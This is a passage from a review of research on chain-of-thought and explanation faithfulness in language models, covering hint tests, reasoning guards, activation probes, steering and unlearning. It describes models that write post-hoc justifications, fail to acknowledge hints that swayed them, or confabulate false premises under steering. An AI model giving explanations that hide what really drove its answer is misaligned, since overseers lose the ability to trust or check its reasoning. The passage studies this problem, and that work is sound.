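| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. The gain in accuracy poorly predicted how often this happened. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other task except AQuA. Reasoning can change many answers without improving accuracy if it makes about as many correct answers wrong as it fixes.

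Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models changed their answers less often when they were larger or the sums were easier. The researchers suggest that a model relies less on its written reasoning when it can already answer without it. These models date from 2023 or earlier and wrote very short chains of reasoning, so the figures may not apply to current reasoning models. The results also don't contradict Siegel and colleagues' finding that larger models give more faithful explanations, because that study measured whether explanations mention influential words.

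### How often reasoning changes the first answer

In August 2025, Lewis-Lim and colleagues published a study of tasks where written reasoning often adds little accuracy. Most of their questions came from datasets where earlier research had found little or no benefit from such reasoning, including common-sense questions and short stories that require some deduction. They also used questions from law school admission tests and graduate-level science.

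They compared instruction-tuned models, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good outputs), and distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating a stronger reasoning model.

For each question $x$, the model wrote reasoning steps $r_1, \ldots, r_N$ and a final answer $A$. The researchers then went back and added the steps one at a time, each time asking for an answer based on the reasoning so far. They recorded the probability of the final answer among the available options:

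$$c_i = P(A \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_i), \qquad i = 0, 1, \ldots, N$$

Here $c_0$ is the model's confidence in its eventual answer before it writes any reasoning. The confidence values should change if the reasoning helps determine the answer.

For instruction-tuned models, confidence was mostly steady, though it changed more on the graduate-level science questions. Of the two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B's confidence was often steady, while QwQ-32B's changed noticeably even when its answer stayed the same. In distilled models, confidence in the final answer clearly rose, often with a sharp jump near the end.

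Lewis-Lim and colleagues interpret the late jump as a sign that the model needed the whole chain. But a chain of thought usually states its conclusion in the last few sentences, so the jump may come from the model copying that conclusion. The chain would still be influencing the model's answer, but the jump wouldn't show that every earlier step was necessary.

The distilled models changed their first answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models. When reasoning models changed their answer, they were more likely than instruction-tuned models to be correcting a mistake.

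The figure for distilled models is high partly because some of them answer badly without reasoning. On five-option common-sense questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 19% without reasoning, about the same as guessing, and 86% with it. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family, scored 87% without reasoning and 86% with it. So a model of this size can answer these questions without writing out any reasoning, but the distilled model depended on doing so. On reading comprehension, however, it scored 86% with or without reasoning.

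Influence and faithfulness did not go together. The researchers added the professor and metadata hints described earlier and measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged using a hint when the answer switched to the hinted option. They adjusted these scores for switches that would have happened by chance. The ranges below cover the different models and the two datasets used for this test:

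| Kind of model | First answer changed | Acknowledged professor hint | Acknowledged metadata hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 25% | 0.01–0.11 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Reasoning | 24% | 0.40–0.42 | 0.33–0.72 |
| Distilled | 65% | 0.33–0.51 | 0.00–0.41 |

Instruction-tuned and reasoning models changed their first answers about equally often, but reasoning models acknowledged the hints far more often. Distilled models changed their answers most often, yet the two smallest hardly ever acknowledged the metadata hint. In these small models, the rise in confidence described earlier looked similar whether or not the reasoning acknowledged the hint. How much reasoning influences an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it shows what led to the answer.

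### Content moderation with and without reasoning

Companies often use a separate classifier, called a guard, to screen what users send to a language model and what the model replies. A guard might label a message "harmful" or "unharmful". Some recent guards write a chain of thought before the label, partly because their developers expect it to improve accuracy.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested that expectation using 127,465 examples, each with labels and written reasoning. Na trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to write the reasoning and then the labels, and another copy to write only the labels. The data and training schedule were otherwise the same. Across 13 public tests of harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals, the copy that reasoned had an average F1 score of 81.35, and the label-only copy scored 81.42.

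For T5-base, an older and smaller model, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97. A label-only classifier with 395 million parameters scored 82.90, slightly higher than the 82.05 scored by GuardReasoner-1B, an existing reasoning guard about three times its size. These results are good evidence that guards don't need written reasoning to do well on these tests.

Na also argues that the reasoning is often post hoc. When the reasoning guard wrote several new chains for the same input, the majority label differed from the original on only about 5% of inputs. A later study of guards that also read images, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), compared labels from pairs of independently written chains. The labels differed for 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of image inputs.

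But this is weak evidence that the label ignores the reasoning. Two chains written by the same model about the same message will usually reach the same conclusion, so their labels would agree even if each label depended entirely on its chain. Suppose the label always matches the chain's conclusion, and a proportion $q$ of the chains for each message conclude "harmful". Two randomly chosen chains then produce different labels with probability

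$$2q(1-q)$$

If $q = 0.987$, this is about 2.6%, close to the rate that Na observed for text. A better test would give the guard reasoning that supports the opposite label. Na's first study also used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the guard's activations. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about the same early in the chain as at the end. This is more direct evidence that the label was settled early, although it doesn't show that the later text had no effect.

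The accuracy comparison can't show whether the reasoning guard used its reasoning either. The label-only guard is a different model, and two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. Its success shows that a model can learn the task without written reasoning, but the reasoning guard may depend on what it writes, as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did on common-sense questions. The T5 result suggests some dependence. Na attributes the lower score to errors that build up as the model generates text, which could affect the label only if the label depended on that text.

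Sometimes a guard's label doesn't follow from its reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes *under-enforcement*, where the reasoning identifies harmful content but the label is "unharmful", and *over-enforcement*, where the reasoning describes acceptable content but the label is "harmful". Both occurred in a guard with ordinary training on reasoning and labels.

To find these cases, the researchers had a language model score from 1 to 10 how well each label followed from the reasoning. Reasoning that reached the opposite conclusion to the label scored between 1 and 3. Another score measured whether the reasoning applied the safety policy correctly. Groups of examples with lower combined scores had lower F1 scores, so an inconsistency may be a useful warning that the label is wrong. But the scores depend on the judging model, and reasoning that supports the right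 label loses points if it omits a type of harm.

Wang and colleagues then trained guards on examples with high scores and aligned the activations involved in writing the reasoning with those involved in choosing the label. The larger guard's average consistency score rose from about 8 to above 9. That guard's F1 scores were 81.58 for harmful prompts and 81.65 for harmful responses, slightly higher than the 80.82 and 81.22 of an 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner.

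When the label contradicts the reasoning, something other than the reasoning's conclusion must have determined the label. But agreement between them doesn't show that the reasoning determined the label. In this study, DeepSeek-R1 received the correct labels before writing the reasoning for the training examples. A guard model trained on these examples could learn to base its label on its reasoning, or to write reasoning that fits the label it was already likely to give. Either would produce high consistency scores.

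### When the label ignores the edit

If a researcher changes the reasoning and the label stays the same, the label may not have depended on the reasoning. But the model may also have corrected an error that the change introduced.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found many such corrections in open reasoning models. They started with mathematics, science and logic problems that all of the models could solve, interrupted the reasoning at five different points, and made one of seven changes. These included adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The model then continued its reasoning eight times from that point.

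Most of the models still usually reached the correct answer. After one false statement about multiplying by nine, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Sentences expressing doubt made up about 15% of normal reasoning but became much more common just after most of the changes. In these cases the model may have needed the reasoning to reach its answer, because it used the later text to undo the edit. Lanham and colleagues also let the model continue reasoning after they inserted a mistake, so it could have corrected the mistake in some of the cases where its answer didn't change.

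Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed many of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, although the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Lanham and colleagues, by contrast, found that paraphrasing made little difference. Their model wrote only a few sentences and had no special training in long reasoning, so there may have been little self-correction for paraphrasing to remove.

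A model can also recover from an edit without detecting it, because long chains often repeat information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that removed or replaced a single step. Even when that step was important, the model could still reach the correct answer from the remaining steps. Editing one sentence therefore tests the influence of that sentence, and the whole chain may matter much more.

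The model might also detect that its reasoning has been changed and behave differently as a result. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open reasoning models. The models detected changes no better than chance when they weren't warned that their reasoning might contain them, and usually only slightly better when they were. They were also about as good at detecting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own.

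The models did better when the researchers told them that someone had inserted an irrelevant step and asked them to find it. On one set of exam questions, they found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. But they detected paraphrased or deleted steps only a few percent of the time. Suspicion of tampering probably doesn't explain most of the unchanged answers in these models, though a model can correct a false statement without suspecting that someone else wrote it. The study couldn't include the leading proprietary models because their providers don't let users supply the beginning of a chain of thought.

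An explanation may be accurate even if deleting it leaves the label unchanged, since a correct description doesn't have to influence the label. Lanham and colleagues also note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

### When the label follows the edit

Now suppose the researcher changes the explanation to "The candidate has a computer science degree", although the résumé still lists biology. If the label becomes "yes", the new sentence influenced the label. But the result doesn't show that the model needed the original sentence to answer "no", because it might have given the same answer without writing any explanation.

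Removing a model's reasoning can give very different results from replacing it with misleading reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that removing the reasoning rarely changed the answer, but replacing it with misleading reasoning often did, even on a task where reasoning added little accuracy. A researcher who tested only misleading replacements could easily overestimate how much the model relied on its own reasoning.

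If the altered explanation ends with "so this candidate should go through", the model may just copy that conclusion into the label. To test whether the stated reason matters, the researcher should change the reason and remove any sentence that reveals the label. For a similar reason, Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of each chain of thought, since the answer almost always appeared near the end.

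An explanation can also influence the label while leaving out an important cause. The biased screener's assessment, which never mentioned the women's chess club, would pass this test, but editing it would not reveal that the club had affected what the model wrote. A researcher would have to remove "women's" from the résumé and let the model write both the assessment and the label again to discover that.

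Because of these gaps, scores from truncating the written reasoning or inserting mistakes into it are best used to compare how much answers depend on that reasoning under different methods. Researchers have used them this way to evaluate a method that splits a question into subquestions and answers each one separately. A higher score means that the method's answers depend more on the text, but the text could still omit the reason the model wrote it.

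## Looking inside the model for the label before the explanation is written

Almost all the tests described so far work without examining the network's activations. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that such tests measure only whether the model's outputs fit together, which they call self-consistency, rather than faithfulness. A model might compute the label with one set of parameters and write the explanation with another, and the label and explanation could still agree.

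The objection is right about explanations that pass the test, but it is weaker against those that fail, because an inserted word that changes the label is a cause of the new label whatever happened inside the network. Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

They also ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of explanations passed, depending on the test. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because some tests concern explanations written after the label and others reasoning written before it.

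### Comparing what drives the label with what drives the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input word contributes to the label and to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among several contributors. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of the model's output when the model sees only the set $S$ of input words and the rest are masked. With $N$ words in the input, the contribution of word $j$ is

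$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{j\}} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big)$$

This is the average change in probability from adding the word to a selection of the others. The number of selections doubles with every extra word, so the researchers use a random sample of them. They rescale the contributions to make them comparable, and for the explanation they average over all its tokens. If $a_j$ is the rescaled contribution of word $j$ to the label and $b_j$ is its contribution to the explanation, then

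$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1. Suppose "biology", "women's" and "local" contribute 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to the label "no", and 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to the sentence "no computer science degree". The score is then about 0.43, because the label depends mainly on "women's" and the sentence mainly on "biology".

On three of the tasks, the average scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the versions without chat training, and the researchers found no trend with model size.

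The objection also applies to CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank say measures self-consistency too. They argue that it comes closer to the model's inner workings than tests that compare only the final text. But CC-SHAP works by masking words and recording output probabilities, so it doesn't examine the activations. It also doesn't check what the explanation says. The biased screener described earlier could therefore get a high score, because "women's" would contribute heavily to both its assessment and its label, even though the assessment doesn't mention the chess club.

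### Reading the answer before the reasoning

A more direct approach is to look for the label in the activations before the model has written any reasoning. Cox and colleagues did this with five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement follows from a description of how three things are ordered. Each prompt contained four worked examples with reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

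The researchers recorded the activations at that last colon for 500 training questions. They then grouped the questions by the answer that the model went on to give. Let $x_i$ be the activations for question $i$ at one layer, and $D_c$ the set of questions that the model answered with $c$. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{i \in D_c} x_i, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

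The vector $w$ points from the average "no" towards the average "yes". For each of 500 new questions, the researchers measured how closely the activations $x$ pointed in that direction, using the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

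They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and edited the reasoning in two ways. In one, they replaced it with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small changes so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Task | Change in accuracy with reasoning (points) | AUC before reasoning | Answer changed when reasoning removed | Answer changed when reasoning misleading |
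|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | −10.4 to +11.8 | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgement | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | +7.4 to +11.2 | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms and social judgement, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, and reasoning added about one point of accuracy or less on average. On logical deduction, the probe did much worse, and reasoning added almost ten points on average. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models often work out the answers to the logic questions while writing.

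The probe wasn't just detecting the correct answer. With reasoning, the smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have mispredicted the model's answer on many of the questions it got wrong.

Individual models fit the pattern less closely. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on the logic task, but it also had the highest AUC there. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the AUC on logic was only 0.69, yet removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers. A low AUC therefore doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning. The activations may contain the answer in a form that a simple probe misses, or the model may compute it only when the prompt asks for it.

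The gain in accuracy is also an imperfect guide to whether the model used its reasoning. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 12 points higher on anachronisms with reasoning, but the reasoning text is unlikely to have produced that gain, because the probe could already read the model's final answers before the reasoning began. The prompts also differed, because the researchers removed the reasoning from the worked examples when they asked for an answer alone.

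On anachronisms, misleading reasoning often overturned answers that were almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning was written. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly". An employer who reads the screener's reasoning could therefore be reading a justification for a decision already formed, even though altering that reasoning could still change the decision.

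### Pushing the model towards the other answer

Information can be present in the activations without affecting the answer. To test whether the probe's direction mattered, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and always steered it towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to $w$.

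In every model and task, steering along $w$ changed answers more often than steering along the random vectors. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random vectors had less effect on them. In the other models, the random vectors also changed many answers, and the share they changed tended to level off at around 50%. Cox and colleagues point out that a model whose reasoning had broken down would guess, and guessing between two options changes half of the answers.

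In one question about sport, the model had to judge whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. Without steering, it answered that it wasn't. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. The researchers call this *confabulation*, in which the model writes something false that supports the new answer. In *non-entailment*, the stated premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them. For example, one steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called that same statement implausible.

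GPT-5-mini classified a random sample of 200 steered responses and labeled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as both. When it classified the same responses again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Responses with both faults became relatively more common as the steering grew stronger, so some of the changed answers probably came from general damage to the steered model's reasoning.

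Cox and colleagues reply that damage alone can't explain the results, because steering along $w$ had a larger effect than an equally large push in a random direction. They add that inventing a false premise to fit a conclusion requires coherent reasoning. They also consider whether steering changed the answer by first changing the written reasoning. The non-entailment cases count against this, because the reasoning in them still supported the original answer.

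But the researchers steered every token, including the answer. In cases of non-entailment, they may only have pushed the model to write the other option at the end. They acknowledge this and don't claim to have edited an earlier decision. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help to distinguish a changed decision from a direct push on the answer. The experiment is good evidence that $w$ affects the answer, but weaker evidence that it represents a decision made before the reasoning. It also provides little evidence about how often models invent premises when nobody steers them.

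The probe may be detecting a more general concept than "my answer is A". When the researchers translated the probe vectors into words, some vectors corresponded to concepts such as "impossible". The researchers suggest that the models represent ideas like implausibility, and that these determine the answer in context. If so, when a model explains a label by calling the sentence implausible, the explanation could be post hoc and still accurately describe part of what produced the label.

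### Larger models and reasoning models

All five of those models are small, and none had special training in long reasoning. Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms but was considerably lower on the other tasks, and steering changed few answers, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models rely more on the text they write to reach an answer.

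In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used exam questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recall, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. At points throughout the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: using a probe to read the activations, making the model answer immediately, and having a separate language model read the text so far. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used one that combines information across many tokens.

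On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the text indicated an answer. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together, though less closely for GPT-OSS. The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast accuracy rose for the probe and for the text reader. The difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS.

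Early answers are not limited to small models. Among DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions, the final answer was easier to read early on in the larger models. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues without revealing an answer that the model already strongly favours. Such text may simply not have reached its conclusion yet, although the term suggests pretence. They also found that passages where the model backtracked or changed course occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially, which suggests that such passages often reflect real uncertainty.

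Steering can also work on some reasoning models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) examined how models decide whether to call an external tool, a choice between a few options, much like classification. A simple probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the reasoning, in some cases before its first token. Steering changed behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

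### When a readable answer is not yet a decision

A probe can succeed long before the model's answer becomes stable. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes when information about an answer is present from when the model's preference for that answer settles. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that several families of reasoning models typically moved from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer partway through the reasoning, often in a single step. The remaining steps did not change the answer's probability.

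*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition in three training stages of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The models could often give the correct sum straight after the prompt, but not when interrupted partway through their reasoning. Halfway through, at most 19% of runs had reached a correct answer that remained correct at every later check. An interrupted model may output a partial result, so the drop doesn't mean it had lost the answer.

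Dalton also trained probes to detect whether a column of the sum would receive a carried digit. At the end of the prompt, the probes were right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common case. Yet steering along the probe's direction affected the answer no more than steering in random directions. So a probe can detect relevant information without finding a direction that controls the output. Labelling a film review usually doesn't require intermediate results, as addition does, so late decisions may be less common in classification.

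A small experiment suggests that a model's internal state can also favour one answer just before the model gives another. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to get a car washed. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen3-8B's state just before it gave its recommendation. In five of the six runs that ended with "drive", the reading was still "walk". The second model answered "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated text, so a general tendency to give that answer doesn't fully explain the result. However, six runs is a very small sample, and the second model's success depended heavily on how Jo worded the question.

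### Detecting answers that follow a hint

Researchers can also use probes to look for the influence of a hint that the reasoning doesn't mention. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer in metadata tags, or an earlier answer attributed to the model. They called a response *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, and *aligned* if it had also chosen that option without the hint. Someone who sees only the response given with the hint may be unable to tell which kind it is.

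The researchers trained probes to detect whether a hint had changed the model's answer, using activations from either just before or just after the reasoning. They excluded reasoning that contained words such as "expert" or "metadata", except with the earlier-answer hint, which needed no such filter. For comparison, GPT-5-nano made the same judgment after reading the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. The probes using activations from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. Those using activations from after it did better, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

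In a harder test, the early probe also had to rule out cases where the model would not follow the hint. Its AUC, averaged over datasets or types of hint, was between 0.65 and 0.82. The probe is useful for flagging suspicious cases, but it still makes many errors.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from many labelled examples of the same model responding to the same type of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the hint and the text to judge. A stronger model, or one given labelled examples, might do better. The early probe may also be detecting the model's uncertainty about the question, since a model is probably easier to sway when it has no strong preference. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes use and whether those features cause the model to follow the hint.

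They also tested whether a probe could identify the hinted option itself. In one setting with Qwen, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. They interpret this as the model returning to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could often identify the hinted option at the end even when the model had chosen a different option, so finding a hint in the activations doesn't establish that the model used it.

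### Checking the reasons that an explanation gives

Finding an early label shows that the reasoning may be post hoc, but it doesn't show whether the stated reasons are accurate. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) test the reasons given in explanations that the model writes after its label. They criticise CC-SHAP and similar methods for comparing which inputs or parts of the network matter without examining what the activations represent.

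Suppose a model labels a news article "business" and explains that it discusses company profits. A second language model extracts the concepts that the explanation mentions. For each concept, the researchers compute a vector $v_c$, the average activations for texts that contain the concept minus the average for texts that don't. They then subtract that vector from the activations $h$ as the model classifies the article, and fit a straight line to the probability of the original label $\ell$:

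$$h' = h - \lambda v_c, \qquad P(\ell \mid x, \lambda) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\lambda$$

The strength $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. If the concept supports the label, removing it should lower the label's probability, so $\beta_1$ should be negative. The paper's formulas count a concept as important when $\beta_1$ is positive, presumably because of a sign error. The faithfulness score is the share of the explanation's concepts that count as important.

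The researchers applied this to AGNews, a set of news articles, and Ledgar, a set of legal documents. The table gives the average faithfulness scores, separated by whether the model's label was correct:

| Model | AGNews, correct label | AGNews, wrong label | Ledgar, correct label | Ledgar, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
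| Gemma 2 27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

Explanations of correct labels had higher scores in six of the eight comparisons. Larger models didn't consistently do better. On news articles, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored 22 points higher than the 27-billion-parameter version when their labels were correct. Some unfaithful explanations cited business concepts for articles that the model had labelled "world" news, or the reverse.

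A high score means that the concepts in the explanation affected the label, but the score doesn't account for concepts the explanation leaves out. If a screener's explanation cites a missing degree that affected the label but omits a women's chess club that mattered more, it still scores 100%. The method also needs a list of concepts prepared in advance, and the researchers used only explanations whose concepts they could detect in the activations. Some concepts are also close to the labels themselves, so removing "business" from an article classified as business news may remove much of the label along with the reason.

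### Making a model unlearn a reasoning step

Another approach changes the model's parameters. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into written reasoning, but a model may still recover the correct information from its parameters. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes contextual faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the written reasoning) from parametric faithfulness (whether the written reasoning matches what is stored in the model's parameters).

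They used four instruction-tuned models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, including sports questions like those Cox and colleagues used. Each model wrote its reasoning, and the researchers split it into sentences. They then trained a copy of the model to make one sentence less probable, adjusting only a part of the network that earlier research had linked to stored facts, and asked the altered copy for an answer without any reasoning. They counted the reasoning as faithful if unlearning at least one of its sentences changed the answer.

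This happened for 22% to 71% of the chains of thought, depending on the model and task. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the rate was higher than when the researchers inserted a mistake into the text. Tests that edit only the text may therefore miss reasoning that matches the model's stored knowledge. The altered models also often wrote reasoning that supported a different answer.

Unlearning could change an answer by damaging the model, so Tutek and colleagues checked for this. On other questions from the same dataset, the altered models kept about 95% or more of their original answers on average, and their scores on a general exam hardly changed. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on faithfulness, because when an answer doesn't change, the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer.

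However, some of the changes may have a simpler cause. In one of the researchers' examples, an influential sentence directly stated the answer. Training the model to make that sentence less probable could also make the answer less probable, even if the model hadn't used the sentence to reach it. People also rated how well each step supported the answer, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that step. A plausible step need not be influential, so the weak correlation isn't evidence against the method.

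The test also applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava note when they use it, so it excludes cases where writing the reasoning changed the answer. It works better for general knowledge than for facts about a particular input. A researcher could make the screening model unlearn that senior software engineers usually need a computer science degree, but the applicant's biology degree would still be in the résumé.

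## Classification tasks where the decision rule is known

Inserting words, editing reasoning and reading activations give indirect evidence of what determined a label. Researchers can test a model's explanations better by choosing the decision rule themselves. They label inputs by a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'", get a model to reproduce the labels, and ask it to state the rule. If the model's labels follow the rule closely, researchers can compare its explanation with the rule instead of with an estimate of what determined the labels.

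Stating the rule correctly doesn't always show that the model has information about its own computation. If the labelled examples are in the prompt, the model can infer the rule from them, as any reader could. It might also guess, because simple rules are often obvious. The most informative tests therefore use rules that are hard to guess and require the model to state them without examples in the prompt.

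### Stating a rule learned from examples

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a dataset of true-or-false classification tasks based on 29 kinds of rule. Most inputs are strings of five words or numbers. Under the rule "contains the word 'card'", the correct label for "stick iron card differ foot" is "True", and for "cardinal unit many allow stand" it is "False". The model sees labelled examples, a statement that the pattern is very simple, and a new input to label. In separate tasks, it sees labelled examples and either picks the rule from two options or writes it in its own words.

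Ordinary inputs often fit several rules. If every example is in lower case, the examples don't show whether the rule treats "DOG" the same as "dog". The researchers therefore added 15 kinds of unusual input, including misspellings, synonyms, translations, extra spaces and instructions to give a particular label. They accepted a written rule if it matched the model's labels on both ordinary and unusual inputs, even if it wasn't the rule they had intended. They checked hundreds of answers by hand and found no unintended rule that matched.

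Even this can't prove that a model uses the intended rule. The researchers point out that a model could be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" instead of "contains 'lizard'", and nobody would notice unless a test included the made-up word.

In the first experiment, the models learned each rule only from 64 examples in the prompt. For each model, the researchers used the three rules that it applied most accurately to ordinary inputs:

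| Model | Ordinary inputs labelled correctly | Unusual inputs labelled correctly | Picked the right rule from two | Wrote the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (a smaller GPT-3) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

GPT-3 labelled inputs almost as well as GPT-4 but could hardly ever write the rule. The comparison isn't exact, because the three rules could differ between models and GPT-4 had also learned to follow instructions.

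GPT-4's success may not reflect any knowledge of how it labelled the inputs. Sherburn and colleagues found that a person needs only 16 ordinary examples to work out even the most complex rule, and GPT-4 had 64. They acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a model that examines its own reasoning from one that writes the most likely continuation of the prompt.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3 on labelled inputs for ten rules until it was more than 90% accurate on both ordinary and unusual inputs. When they asked it to write the rules, it was wrong all 200 times. They then trained it on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. There were still seven rules it never stated correctly, including "starts with the word W" and "ends with the word W". It did best on a rule requiring two words in sorted order, which it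 stated correctly 40% of the time.

Many of the wrong answers were close. For the rule "ends with 'sharp'", the trained model wrote that the input "contains the word 'sharp' and a noun". This explanation would probably pass an insertion test for faithfulness like the one Atanasova and colleagues used, because it mentions the word that matters, but someone who relied on it would mislabel many inputs. When researchers know the rule, they can check whether an explanation correctly describes how a word affects the label, as well as whether it mentions the word.

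GPT-3's failure isn't clear evidence that it lacked access to its own computation either. The prompts still contained labelled examples, from which it could have inferred the rule without any self-knowledge, so it may simply have been bad at describing patterns. It may also have learned something messier than the intended rules. When the researchers left inputs with Markdown formatting out of the training data, the model labelled such inputs with more than 90% accuracy for only three of the ten rules.

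### Reporting weights that the model was never shown

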